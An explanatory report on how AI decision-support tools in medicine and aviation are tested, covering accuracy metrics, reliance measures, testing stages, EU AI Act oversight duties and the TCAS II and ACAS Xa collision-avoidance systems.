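# Testing AI decision-support tools in safety-critical settings: from requirements to test procedures, and from tests to field performance

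## What a test of a decision-support tool has to measure

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospital staff use such tools to spot patients who are getting worse, to mark suspicious areas on scans and to choose drug doses. Pilots use them to avoid other aircraft, and military planners use them to compare courses of action. In medicine, the term covers everything from computerised reminders to diagnostic software, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

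A setting is safety-critical when a wrong decision can kill or injure someone. On a hospital ward, a doctor sees a warning that a patient will probably deteriorate in the next few hours, reads the chart, examines the patient and decides whether to start treatment. In a cockpit, a collision-avoidance system detects another aircraft on a converging path and issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Both people make the final decision, but the doctor has time to look for other evidence, while the pilot has only seconds. This difference matters under US law. The FDA interprets the law as exempting decision software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the software is meant to let them review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, which takes time.

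Laws such as the EU AI Act, and the standards that go with them, require these tools to be robust, transparent, accountable and overseen by people, but those terms do not specify what a tester should do. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that safety-critical systems with machine-learning parts still need new testing methods. It also notes that medical tools advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, whereas engineers in many safety-critical fields expect to demonstrate that a system is safe before anyone uses it, without counting on a human to step in. The safety case for a decision-support tool includes the human, so testing the software alone leaves part of the system untested.

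Field performance, meaning how the tool affects decisions and outcomes in ordinary use, is ultimately what matters. The value of a test therefore depends on its predictive validity, meaning how well its result forecasts field performance.

### From a requirement to a test

Turning a requirement into a test takes five decisions, each of which can change the result: how to restate the requirement as a claim that evidence could prove false, what to measure, what counts as a pass, what the test conditions will be, and who or what is being tested.

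Human oversight means that people monitor a system and step in when it errs, to make harm less likely or less severe. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a catalogue of ways to verify legal requirements, contains two entries that a tester could start from. Under "manual override", the tester confirms that a human operator can take control at any time. Under "supervisory control", the tester assesses whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. If a hospital buys a tool that recommends insulin doses, an inspector could settle the manual-override claim in an afternoon by rejecting a dose on screen and seeing whether the software accepts the rejection. The supervisory-control claim is about people, and for this tool it might be that ward doctors reject recommended doses that would endanger the patient.

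A test has to measure the share of dangerous doses recommended by the tool that doctors override. To get enough dangerous doses, testers insert planted errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations. The test also has to measure the share of sound doses that doctors override, because a doctor who rejects everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

The test also needs a pass mark. For example, a hospital might require doctors to override at least 95% of the dangerous doses and no more than 10% of the sound ones. These figures are invented for illustration. No formula produces the right ones, which depend on how much harm an overdose does, the consequences of a needless override, and how often the same doctors prescribe a dangerous dose without any tool.

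Test conditions can easily be unrealistic. Doctors who sit in a quiet room and know that some recommendations are false will probably catch more of them than the same doctors on the ward at four in the morning. If one recommendation in four is wrong in the test but only one in 500 is wrong on the ward, the test measures how well doctors catch errors when they are more suspicious than they would remain over months of use.

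Finally, what a test measures depends on whether it covers the model alone, the doctor using the tool, or the whole operation. Testing the model alone gives the rate of dangerous recommendations. Testing the doctor with the tool gives the override rate. A test of the whole operation includes the pharmacist who checks the order and the nurse who gives the injection, and its natural measure is the number of patients whose blood sugar falls dangerously low. An accurate model does not prove that patients are safe, and a poor override rate does not prove that they come to harm, because a pharmacist may catch what the doctor missed.

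*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods from checklists to experiments. An assessor using a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has warned the overseer about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In an experiment, people monitor the system for a while, and the assessor counts the errors they detect and correctly override. Experiments need specialists, their results may not transfer to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Checklists are easier to use, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That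 would miss the most worrying case, in which the oversight clearly meets every item on the checklist but doctors still let bad doses through.

### Accuracy and the base rate

For a tool that warns of a condition, the basic measures come from comparing its warnings with the truth. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating diagnostic AI, give the standard definitions:

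- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition.
- The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the condition is present.

Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the proportion of patients without it whom the tool doesn't flag. A doctor looking at a warning needs the positive predictive value, which is the proportion of warnings that are correct and depends heavily on the base rate.

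Consider a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 patients of whom 2% have the condition. That makes 200 ill patients, and the tool flags 180 of them and misses 20. Of the 9,800 others it correctly leaves 8,820 alone and wrongly flags 980. The doctors receive 1,160 warnings, 180 of them true, so the positive predictive value is 180/1,160, or about 15.5%. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

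which here is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098). Each true warning arrives with more than five false ones. To make a warning as likely true as false at this base rate, with sensitivity unchanged, the developers would have to raise specificity to about 98.2%.

On a test set in which half the patients are ill, the same tool has a positive predictive value of 90%. A buyer who saw only that figure would be badly misled about how the tool performs on the ward. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can also mislead. On the ward, the tool scores 90%, while a program that never warned anyone would score 98%.

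Many medical studies report a different summary, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, note that an AUC from a study with a hand-picked mix of ill and healthy people cannot determine the positive predictive value or the workload of real screening. They also distinguish good ranking from good calibration, which means, for example, that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. Even a score with both properties is useful only if acting on it at some chosen threshold does more good than harm.

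### Following the tool when it is right

Once a person stands between the software and the decision, four outcomes are possible for each recommendation.

| | Person follows the tool | Person overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person followed. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the person overrode. Suppose the insulin tool makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a doctor follows 81 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance is 10% (9 of 90) and over-reliance is 80% (8 of 10). The doctor agreed with the tool 89% of the time, which sounds good but hides the over-reliance.

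Even so, researchers often report agreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that eight reported the agreement rate, usually alongside better measures. It also argues against using trust questionnaires as a substitute, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it often agrees with them.

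The table also doesn't show whether the recommendation changed the decision, since a doctor who gives the right dose after seeing the right recommendation may have been about to give it anyway. To address this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide, see the advice, and then decide again. They exclude every case in which the first decision matched the advice, because relying on the tool then looks the same as relying on oneself. They calculate two rates from the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switches to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first decision.

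How much of people's agreement with a tool comes from following its advice depends on the task. In the experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged whether faces matched. Their own first answers already agreed with the software in 89% of the cases where its advice was correct and 26% of those where it was wrong, so most of the apparent following of correct advice was agreement that participants had reached on their own.

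The decide-first method may make people examine a tool's advice more critically, because they have already committed to an answer when they see it. Results from such tests may therefore not apply to the many tools that show their output at once. All but two of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of the method. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices, mostly lay people or online workers, and seven used simulated AI, so these experiments are more useful for choosing measures than for predicting the results doctors or pilots would get.

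It is also unclear how reliably users can be expected to accept a tool's good recommendations and reject its bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn to recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all of a tool's errors were random and it beat the doctor on average, the doctor would do best to follow it every time, and human oversight would only add mistakes. Requiring oversight makes sense only where the overseer can tell bad recommendations from good ones, for example by noticing a symptom missing from the software's input. Testers who plant errors also have to choose which kind to plant, because a doctor who catches an absurd dose may still miss a plausible but wrong one.

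### Why rare failures escape tests

The failures that matter most in safety-critical work are often rare, and a clean test record is weak evidence against them. Suppose a tool fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

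(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A tool that fails once in 100 uses would complete this test without a failure about one time in twenty, and a tool that fails once in 200 uses would do so more than one time in five. Lowering the upper bound to one failure in 10,000 uses requires 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

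The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use. Thirty variations on each of ten scenarios are not 300 independent trials. Aziz and colleagues make the same point about medical data, where repeated scans of one patient increase the number of scans but not the number of patients.

Planting errors partly solves this problem. If the insulin tool recommends a dangerous dose once in 500 times, testers would need about 150,000 recommendations to observe 300 natural errors. With planted errors, they can measure the doctors' miss rate directly and multiply it by the tool's error rate. If doctors miss 20% of dangerous doses, one would get past them about once in 2,500 recommendations. This estimate holds only if doctors miss errors as often on the ward as in the test, and if the tool's real errors are no harder to spot than the planted ones. Both assumptions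 could easily fail, since a case that the software gets wrong may well be hard for the doctor too.

Some harms have to be measured directly. Major bile duct injury is a rare accident of gallbladder surgery, and several groups are building software that highlights the anatomy to help surgeons avoid it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, proving that such software prevents injuries will probably take comparative studies across many hospitals and prolonged surveillance, and measuring technical accuracy cannot replace that work.

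### The stages of testing

Medical researchers have the most settled names for the stages a tool goes through, and these names work reasonably well in other fields. Not every tool goes through all the stages or follows this order.

| Stage | What the testers do | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the tool on stored past cases, with no effect on any decision | Whether the tool can separate the cases at all | Faults in live data; anything about users |
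| External validation | Run the finished tool on data from places or periods that its developers did not use | Whether accuracy carries over | Whether staff act well on the output |
| Silent trial | Run the tool on live data and hide its output from the people deciding | Faults in the local data feed; the number of alarms at the real base rate | Reliance, or any effect on decisions |
| Simulation with users | Give users the tool in staged cases, often with planted errors | Over-reliance, under-reliance and responses to rare emergencies | Habits that form over months; real outcomes |
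| Randomised trial | Decide by lot which patients, staff or sites work with the tool | Whether the tool changes outcomes | Very rare harms; effects elsewhere or after an update |
| Monitoring in use | Track accuracy, overrides and outcomes after introduction | Gradual decline, new faults and rare events | Whether the tool caused a change in outcomes |

Some loss of accuracy between a retrospective test and external validation is normal. Aziz and colleagues cite a model for coronary artery disease whose AUC fell from 0.89 on its developers' own data to 0.83 on outside data. They treat the lower figure as information about how much conditions vary rather than as a failure.

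A silent trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants will need surgery for an obstruction. On stored images it reached an AUC of 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital in late 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model was flagging every kidney, so sensitivity rose from 92% to 100% but specificity fell from 69% to zero. The new patients were younger and the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, but adding age and side as inputs barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images brought the AUC back to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 in a second silent trial.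 Further testing on the original archive could not have exposed the fault, because every image in it had the old format.

In a silent trial, the tool's output is hidden from the people who would use it, which protects patients but prevents the trial from testing how users respond to the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how hospital staff in Britain's National Health Service ran their tool this way, partly to rule out automation bias during the evaluation, so they could not measure that bias. In principle, a team could still use the silent period to study how the tool will fit into people's work. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials, most of which reported mainly technical measures such as AUC and much less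 about the people who would use the tools.

Only a randomised trial compares what happened with what would have happened without the tool, so researchers treat it as the strongest evidence of benefit. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, doubt that conventional trials suit AI. A trial often takes several years from design to publication, by which time the developers may have replaced the model. A benefit at one hospital also depends on that hospital's patients and working habits. They propose trials that adapt as the tool changes, alongside continuous monitoring. Their concern about speed is reasonable, but it applies more to tools that change every few months than to those whose developers freeze them for certification.

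During monitoring, a tool's accuracy can hold steady while its benefit disappears because doctors have stopped acting on the alerts, as Fosset and colleagues note. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm in the record, because it led to treatment that worked and the patient never deteriorated. Evidence from the monitoring stage is still limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and included 18. Only some of these followed tools in live use, and none was a prospective trial of an intervention.

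## The EU AI Act: turning legal duties into tests

A company that sells an insulin-dose tool to European hospitals must comply with both the EU's medical device rules and the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence (Manis, 2026, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale*). The device rules start from the purpose that the manufacturer declares, while the AI Act's duty of human oversight also extends to misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which surely includes a tired doctor accepting doses without reading them.

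The Act's detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or identifying people by their faces. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside certification under the safety laws listed in Annex I. One example is an insulin tool that needs such certification as a medical device. The Act calls the company that develops the tool the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer.

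### What Articles 12, 13 and 15 require

Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its daily operation. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, so the provider of an insulin tool has to work out its own list. The biometric list includes the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match.

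*Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The deployer here is the hospital as an organisation, so its pharmacy committee may be satisfied with instructions that the doctor on the night shift never sees.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no figure. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and a provider whose system keeps learning after sale must control feedback loops. For example, an insulin tool that retrained itself on the doses doctors gave would learn partly from its own recommendations, so it would treat any bad dose a doctor failed to catch as a correct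 one.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. For a tester, the immediate problem is that no evidence could yet refute a claim that a system is "robust". Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 works on robustness and concluded that a usable claim must specify the thing under test, the behaviour it must maintain, the condition it must withstand and the criterion for acceptance. For example, laboratories report blood glucose in different units, and the number for the same reading can be 18 times larger in one unit than in another. A provider might claim that when a reading arrives in the wrong unit, the insulin software shows a warning instead of a dose in at least 999 of 1,000 cases.

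Evidence for that claim would not show that the tool can handle a missing kidney result or a change of file format like the one that caused the kidney-ultrasound model in Toronto to fail.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider may build oversight measures into the tool, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

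It is hard to test whether people can catch errors separately from whether they do. If ward doctors miss half of the dangerous doses, the provider can reply that the tool enabled them to catch the errors and that the hospital was understaffed. Article 26 separately requires the hospital to arrange competent oversight, so a bad test result alone does not show who broke the law.

Point (a) covers two separate skills: understanding the tool's capacities and limitations, and monitoring its operation. A doctor may know that the tool does not suit patients on dialysis and still fail to notice that the glucose reading on the screen has not changed for six hours. Testing the monitoring therefore requires a simulated fault, because a quiz can test only what the doctor knows.

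Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. A doctor who can describe automation bias in a questionnaire may still accept a dangerous dose that the tool recommends, so a better test than a questionnaire would compare how often doctors prescribe a dangerous dose with and without the tool's recommendation.

Point (c), correctly interpreting the output, is probably the easiest of the five to test, because each question has a right answer. For example, testers can ask users whether "12 units" means one injection or the whole day, and whether the range beside it describes the patient's likely response or the software's uncertainty.

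Point (d) is the ability to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the tool at all. An inspector has to check that the software accepts an override and also find out how much work overriding takes. If it requires three extra screens and a senior colleague's signature, doctors may rarely override the tool even though they are formally able to.

The last ability, point (e), is to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". For a tool that only gives advice, the safe state includes conditions on the ward as well as in the software. Stopping the software halfway through a medication round could leave an outdated dose on the screen and a nurse waiting for a new one. A proper test would therefore follow the patients until each had a dose worked out by hand.

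### One tool, duty by duty

The table applies these duties to the insulin tool. The Act gives no number for any of them, so the pass marks in the table are only examples.

| Duty | Testable claim | Procedure | Measure | Possible pass mark (illustration only) | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Art. 12) | An outsider can reconstruct any recommendation | Reconstruct 50 random recommendations from the logs | Share recovered in full | 48 of 50 | Whether the doctor thought about the dose |
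| Transparency (Art. 13) | The instructions show which patients the tool does not suit | Doctors read them, then sort 20 short cases | Share sorted correctly | 90% | Whether anyone reads them at work |
| Understanding and monitoring (Art. 14(4)(a)) | Doctors notice a malfunction | Freeze the glucose reading during a simulated shift | Share who notice within 15 minutes | 90% | Slow decline over months |
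| Automation bias (Art. 14(4)(b)) | Wrong advice does not make doctors prescribe dangerous doses | Give matched groups of doctors the same cases, with wrong advice or none | Difference in dangerous prescriptions | At most 2 percentage points | Habits that form with long use |
| Interpretation (Art. 14(4)(c)) | Doctors read the dose and its range correctly | Show 20 screens and ask what each means | Share of correct answers | 95% | Misreading under time pressure |
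| Override (Art. 14(4)(d)) | Doctors reject dangerous doses and keep sound ones | Run a simulated ward round with planted errors | Override rate for each kind of dose | At least 95% of dangerous doses, at most 10% of sound ones | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Stopping (Art. 14(4)(e)) | Staff can stop the tool and treat patients safely | Hold an unannounced shutdown drill | Time until every patient has a dose worked out by hand | 30 minutes | A wider computer failure |
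| Accuracy (Art. 15) | Doses fall within a range that specialists consider safe | Run a silent trial of 5,000 recommendations | Share outside the range | Below 0.5% | Errors that the specialists share; later changes |
| Robustness (Art. 15) | Readings in the wrong unit never produce a dangerous dose | Corrupt 1,000 stored cases | Dangerous doses shown without a warning | None | Every other kind of fault |

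A pass mark needs a confidence level as well as a target rate. Suppose doctors override 19 of 20 dangerous doses, or 95%. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 78% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). To show with the same confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, the doctors would have to catch all of 59 planted errors, or 92 of 93. These counts again assume independent trials, but ten doses shown to one doctor are not independent.

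### Checklists or experiments

Most rows in the table require staff time, and several require a simulation. An auditor could instead turn each duty into a question that someone can answer at a desk. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, compliance guidance from a German research institute, includes yes/no items on whether the system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits" and whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider with very poor test results could truthfully answer yes to both.

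Langer and colleagues still acknowledge a reasonable case for checklists. Checklists follow established audit practice, and small companies without a compliance department need concrete standards to know what to do. Without them, these companies may hold back useful tools, while less scrupulous ones can present almost any arrangement as compliant. Auditors who review an arrangement afterwards are especially easy to persuade, because any form of oversight can look like the best possible one in hindsight.

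However, the checklist has no obvious stopping point. It could include items on the overseer's skills, their training, or the maximum number of hours anyone should spend monitoring. Each item would be a guess about what makes oversight work, and completing the checklist would not test whether that guess was right.

Experiments can compare designs, for example by giving two groups of doctors different explanations of the same recommended doses and counting how many of the bad ones each group rejects. But Langer and colleagues note that reliable conclusions often need several studies, and perhaps a meta-analysis that pools them. Good oversight also varies with the job. Someone watching an autonomous vehicle needs sustained vigilance, while someone checking credit decisions needs training in ethical reasoning. Some of the Act's aims also lack an agreed standard for scoring results. Specialists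 can usually agree that a dose is dangerous, but fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

If a tool could cause a fatal overdose, that risk seems a better reason to run an experiment than an unclear checklist result, which is the trigger Langer and colleagues suggest. The provider could test each major version of the tool with planted errors, as intensive-care researchers have done, and publish the conditions under which doctors passed. Each hospital would then use its checklist to verify that its wards match those conditions. For example, "One doctor covers no more than 20 patients" is a useful item if an experiment has found that doctors miss more bad doses above that number. Hospitals would not each have to run their own study, but someone would still have to decide which conditions matter, and a small rural hospital might match none of them.

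### What "effective" oversight would mean

Neither method can show whether oversight is effective until someone defines "effective". In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (March 2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding levels, which they call handover, error detection and synergy.

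Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the shutdown drill in the table, a tester makes the tool fail openly and measures how quickly and how well the doctors manage without it. The drill would be more informative after a year of use than in the first week, because doctors who rarely calculate a dose may get worse at it.

Error detection is harder, since the tool keeps running and looks normal while its output is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which suggests a way to analyse the results of a planted-error test. Imagine that every dose arouses some degree of suspicion and that a doctor overrides once suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for sound doses and another of equal width for dangerous ones, the distance between the two curves is

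d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of dangerous doses that the doctor overrides, F is the share of sound doses that the doctor overrides, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A doctor who overrides 50% of dangerous doses and 2% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.1. So does a colleague who overrides 80% and 11%. They are equally good at telling the doses apart, and the colleague simply overrides more readily.

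A high threshold may come from a slow or unwelcome override procedure, which the hospital can change, while a low d′ calls for better information or training. Meeting both override pass marks in the table requires a d′ of about 2.9, so neither doctor could do it just by becoming more or less suspicious.

Synergy, at its fullest, means that the person and the tool together do better than either alone. Testing for it requires three groups of cases: doctor alone, tool alone, and doctor with tool. Suppose doctors alone choose a safe dose 92% of the time, the tool alone 95%, and the two together 94%. The tool has helped the doctors, but their oversight has made the final decisions slightly worse than the tool's own recommendations. Detecting such small differences requires large tests. To have the conventional 80% chance of distinguishing 96% from 95%, a tester needs about 6,700 independent decisions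 in each group.

The Act does not specify which level it requires. The stop button in Article 14(4) fits handover and the power to override fits error detection, but nothing in the article clearly requires synergy. A hospital still has good reason to measure synergy, because if the team does worse than the tool alone, oversight is adding risk.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that one overseer is often not enough. They propose at least three layers:

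- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases together, as when a developer notices that accuracy is drifting and retrains the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

A planted-error test on the ward covers only real-time oversight. A dose that is 10% too high looks normal to the doctor who sees it, and the fault becomes visible only across hundreds of patients. To test systemic oversight, a tester could feed gradually worsening data into a copy of the monitoring system and count the days until someone acts. To test compliance oversight, the tester could file a staged incident report and check whether it reaches someone with the authority to suspend the tool.

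When one of these tests goes badly, the framework helps locate the cause. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer had the right information, noticed it and interpreted it correctly, and then whether the overseer could act and had a workable intervention. They turned these questions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The trials showed that the template prompts useful questions, but did not measure whether it helps overseers catch more errors.

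### Reconstructing a past decision

To hold anyone accountable for a decision, an investigator must be able to establish later how it was made. A reconstruction exercise tests whether this is possible. The tester selects past recommendations, some at random and some from difficult moments such as the day of a software update, and gives the logs to an assessor who was not there. The assessor must work out which version of the tool was running, what data it had received, what the screen showed, who acted, what they did and why.

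To score the answers, the tester must know what actually happened. The tester can stage some decisions, film the screen, and mix these decisions in with the real cases a few weeks later. Rerunning the recorded version of the tool on the recorded data should also reproduce the original dose. The tester measures the share of decisions that the assessor recovers in full and how long this takes.

Suppose the tool recommended 14 units of insulin at 02:10 and the doctor accepted. At 02:40 the laboratory sent a test result showing poor kidney function, which slows the removal of insulin from the body, and by morning the patient's blood sugar had fallen dangerously low. If the logs keep only the patient's latest values and not the values on the screen at 02:10, the assessor will wrongly blame the doctor for overlooking the kidney result.

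Recovering the reason for a decision is the hardest part. The appliedAI Institute recommends logging users' changes as well as inputs, outputs and timestamps. Such a log would show that a doctor lowered a dose, but not why. Requiring doctors to select a reason might help, although busy doctors may just pick the first option. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are inadequate for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. It proposes a minimum record of the interaction. Even so, a record of a doctor clicking "accept" after two seconds would suggest, but not prove, that the doctor had not thought about the dose.

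Reconstruction can also fail if a complaint comes too late. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months. If a hospital kept them only that long and a patient complains after a year, the records needed for the reconstruction may be gone, unless the hospital had to keep them under other rules on medical records.

### Standards and dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a provider who follows one complies with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers how AI providers manage quality within their organisations, appeared in October 2026, when the rest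 were still in development.

ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight, was at the committee-draft stage when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025. Publishing it as an ISO/IEC standard would not by itself give it the presumption of compliance, which EU law reserves for harmonised standards.

Lawmakers have postponed the duties, partly because of these delays. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, including medical devices. As of December 2026, then, no provider has had to show that an insulin tool meets Articles 12 to 15.

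A provider that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption avoids recalling products that are already in use, but it also gives providers a reason not to update an ageing model when an update might make it safer.

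Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. For testing, this is largely fair, because the amendments do not change the wording of Articles 12 to 15. The extra time will help testers only if the standards bodies use it to agree on measures and pass marks.

For medical tools, even the wording that will apply is uncertain. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it can limit the AI Act's requirements. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a September press release from the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns that a separate reform of the medical device rules could go further and take medical devices out of the Act. The association's members have a commercial interest in testing, but the Omnibus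 set a precedent by moving machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into its own sector's rules.

Aviation has had that arrangement from the start. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to the makers of aircraft systems only indirectly, through the aviation rules the Commission writes, which must take those requirements into account. The aviation authorities keep their own procedures for deciding whether a system is safe to fly.

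## Aircraft collision avoidance: millions of simulated encounters and real pilots

Aviation authorities rely mainly on simulation to decide whether a collision-avoidance system is safe, because mid-air collisions are too rare to provide useful statistics and too deadly to stage. Engineers simulate huge numbers of close encounters with and without the system and count how many end in a near collision. Each simulation must also include the pilot's response. In the standard model, pilots always follow the system's instructions, although real pilots often don't.

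### How TCAS II and ACAS Xa choose an advisory

Certain commercial aircraft in the US have had to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) since 1993, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation by accident investigator Wagner (2026). The system sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically with their altitude. It uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance, altitude and direction, and to estimate how many seconds remain until that aircraft is closest.

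The crew first hears a traffic advisory and should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre. If the threat grows, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory such as "Climb", "Descend" or "Level off", usually 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, with less time at low altitude. A climb or descent is normally at 1,500 feet per minute, and the system never advises a turn. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one directs its crew up and the other down. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

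Few pilots get much practice responding to real resolution advisories. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), cites an estimate of one advisory per 7,259 flight hours in core European airspace. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, only 36.5% had received one in the previous five years.

TCAS II follows fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand. It assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line, and many other rules deal with cases in which they don't. Changing these rules is slow. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

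ACAS Xa, the airliner version of a newer family called ACAS X, looks almost the same from the cockpit but takes its advisories from a table. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe how MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US government, produced it. The engineers wrote down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. They also assigned a cost to each bad outcome, with a near collision costing far more than a needless alert. A computer then found the cheapest advisory for every situation by dynamic programming, which solves this equation:

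J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, including the altitudes, vertical speeds and time left, and a is a possible advisory, or no advisory. The immediate cost is c, and P is the probability that situation s turns into situation s′ in the next time step. J is the lowest expected total cost from a given situation onward. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft have missed each other, and works backwards one step at a time. In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the situation once a second and looks up the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages over a set of possible positions and speeds.

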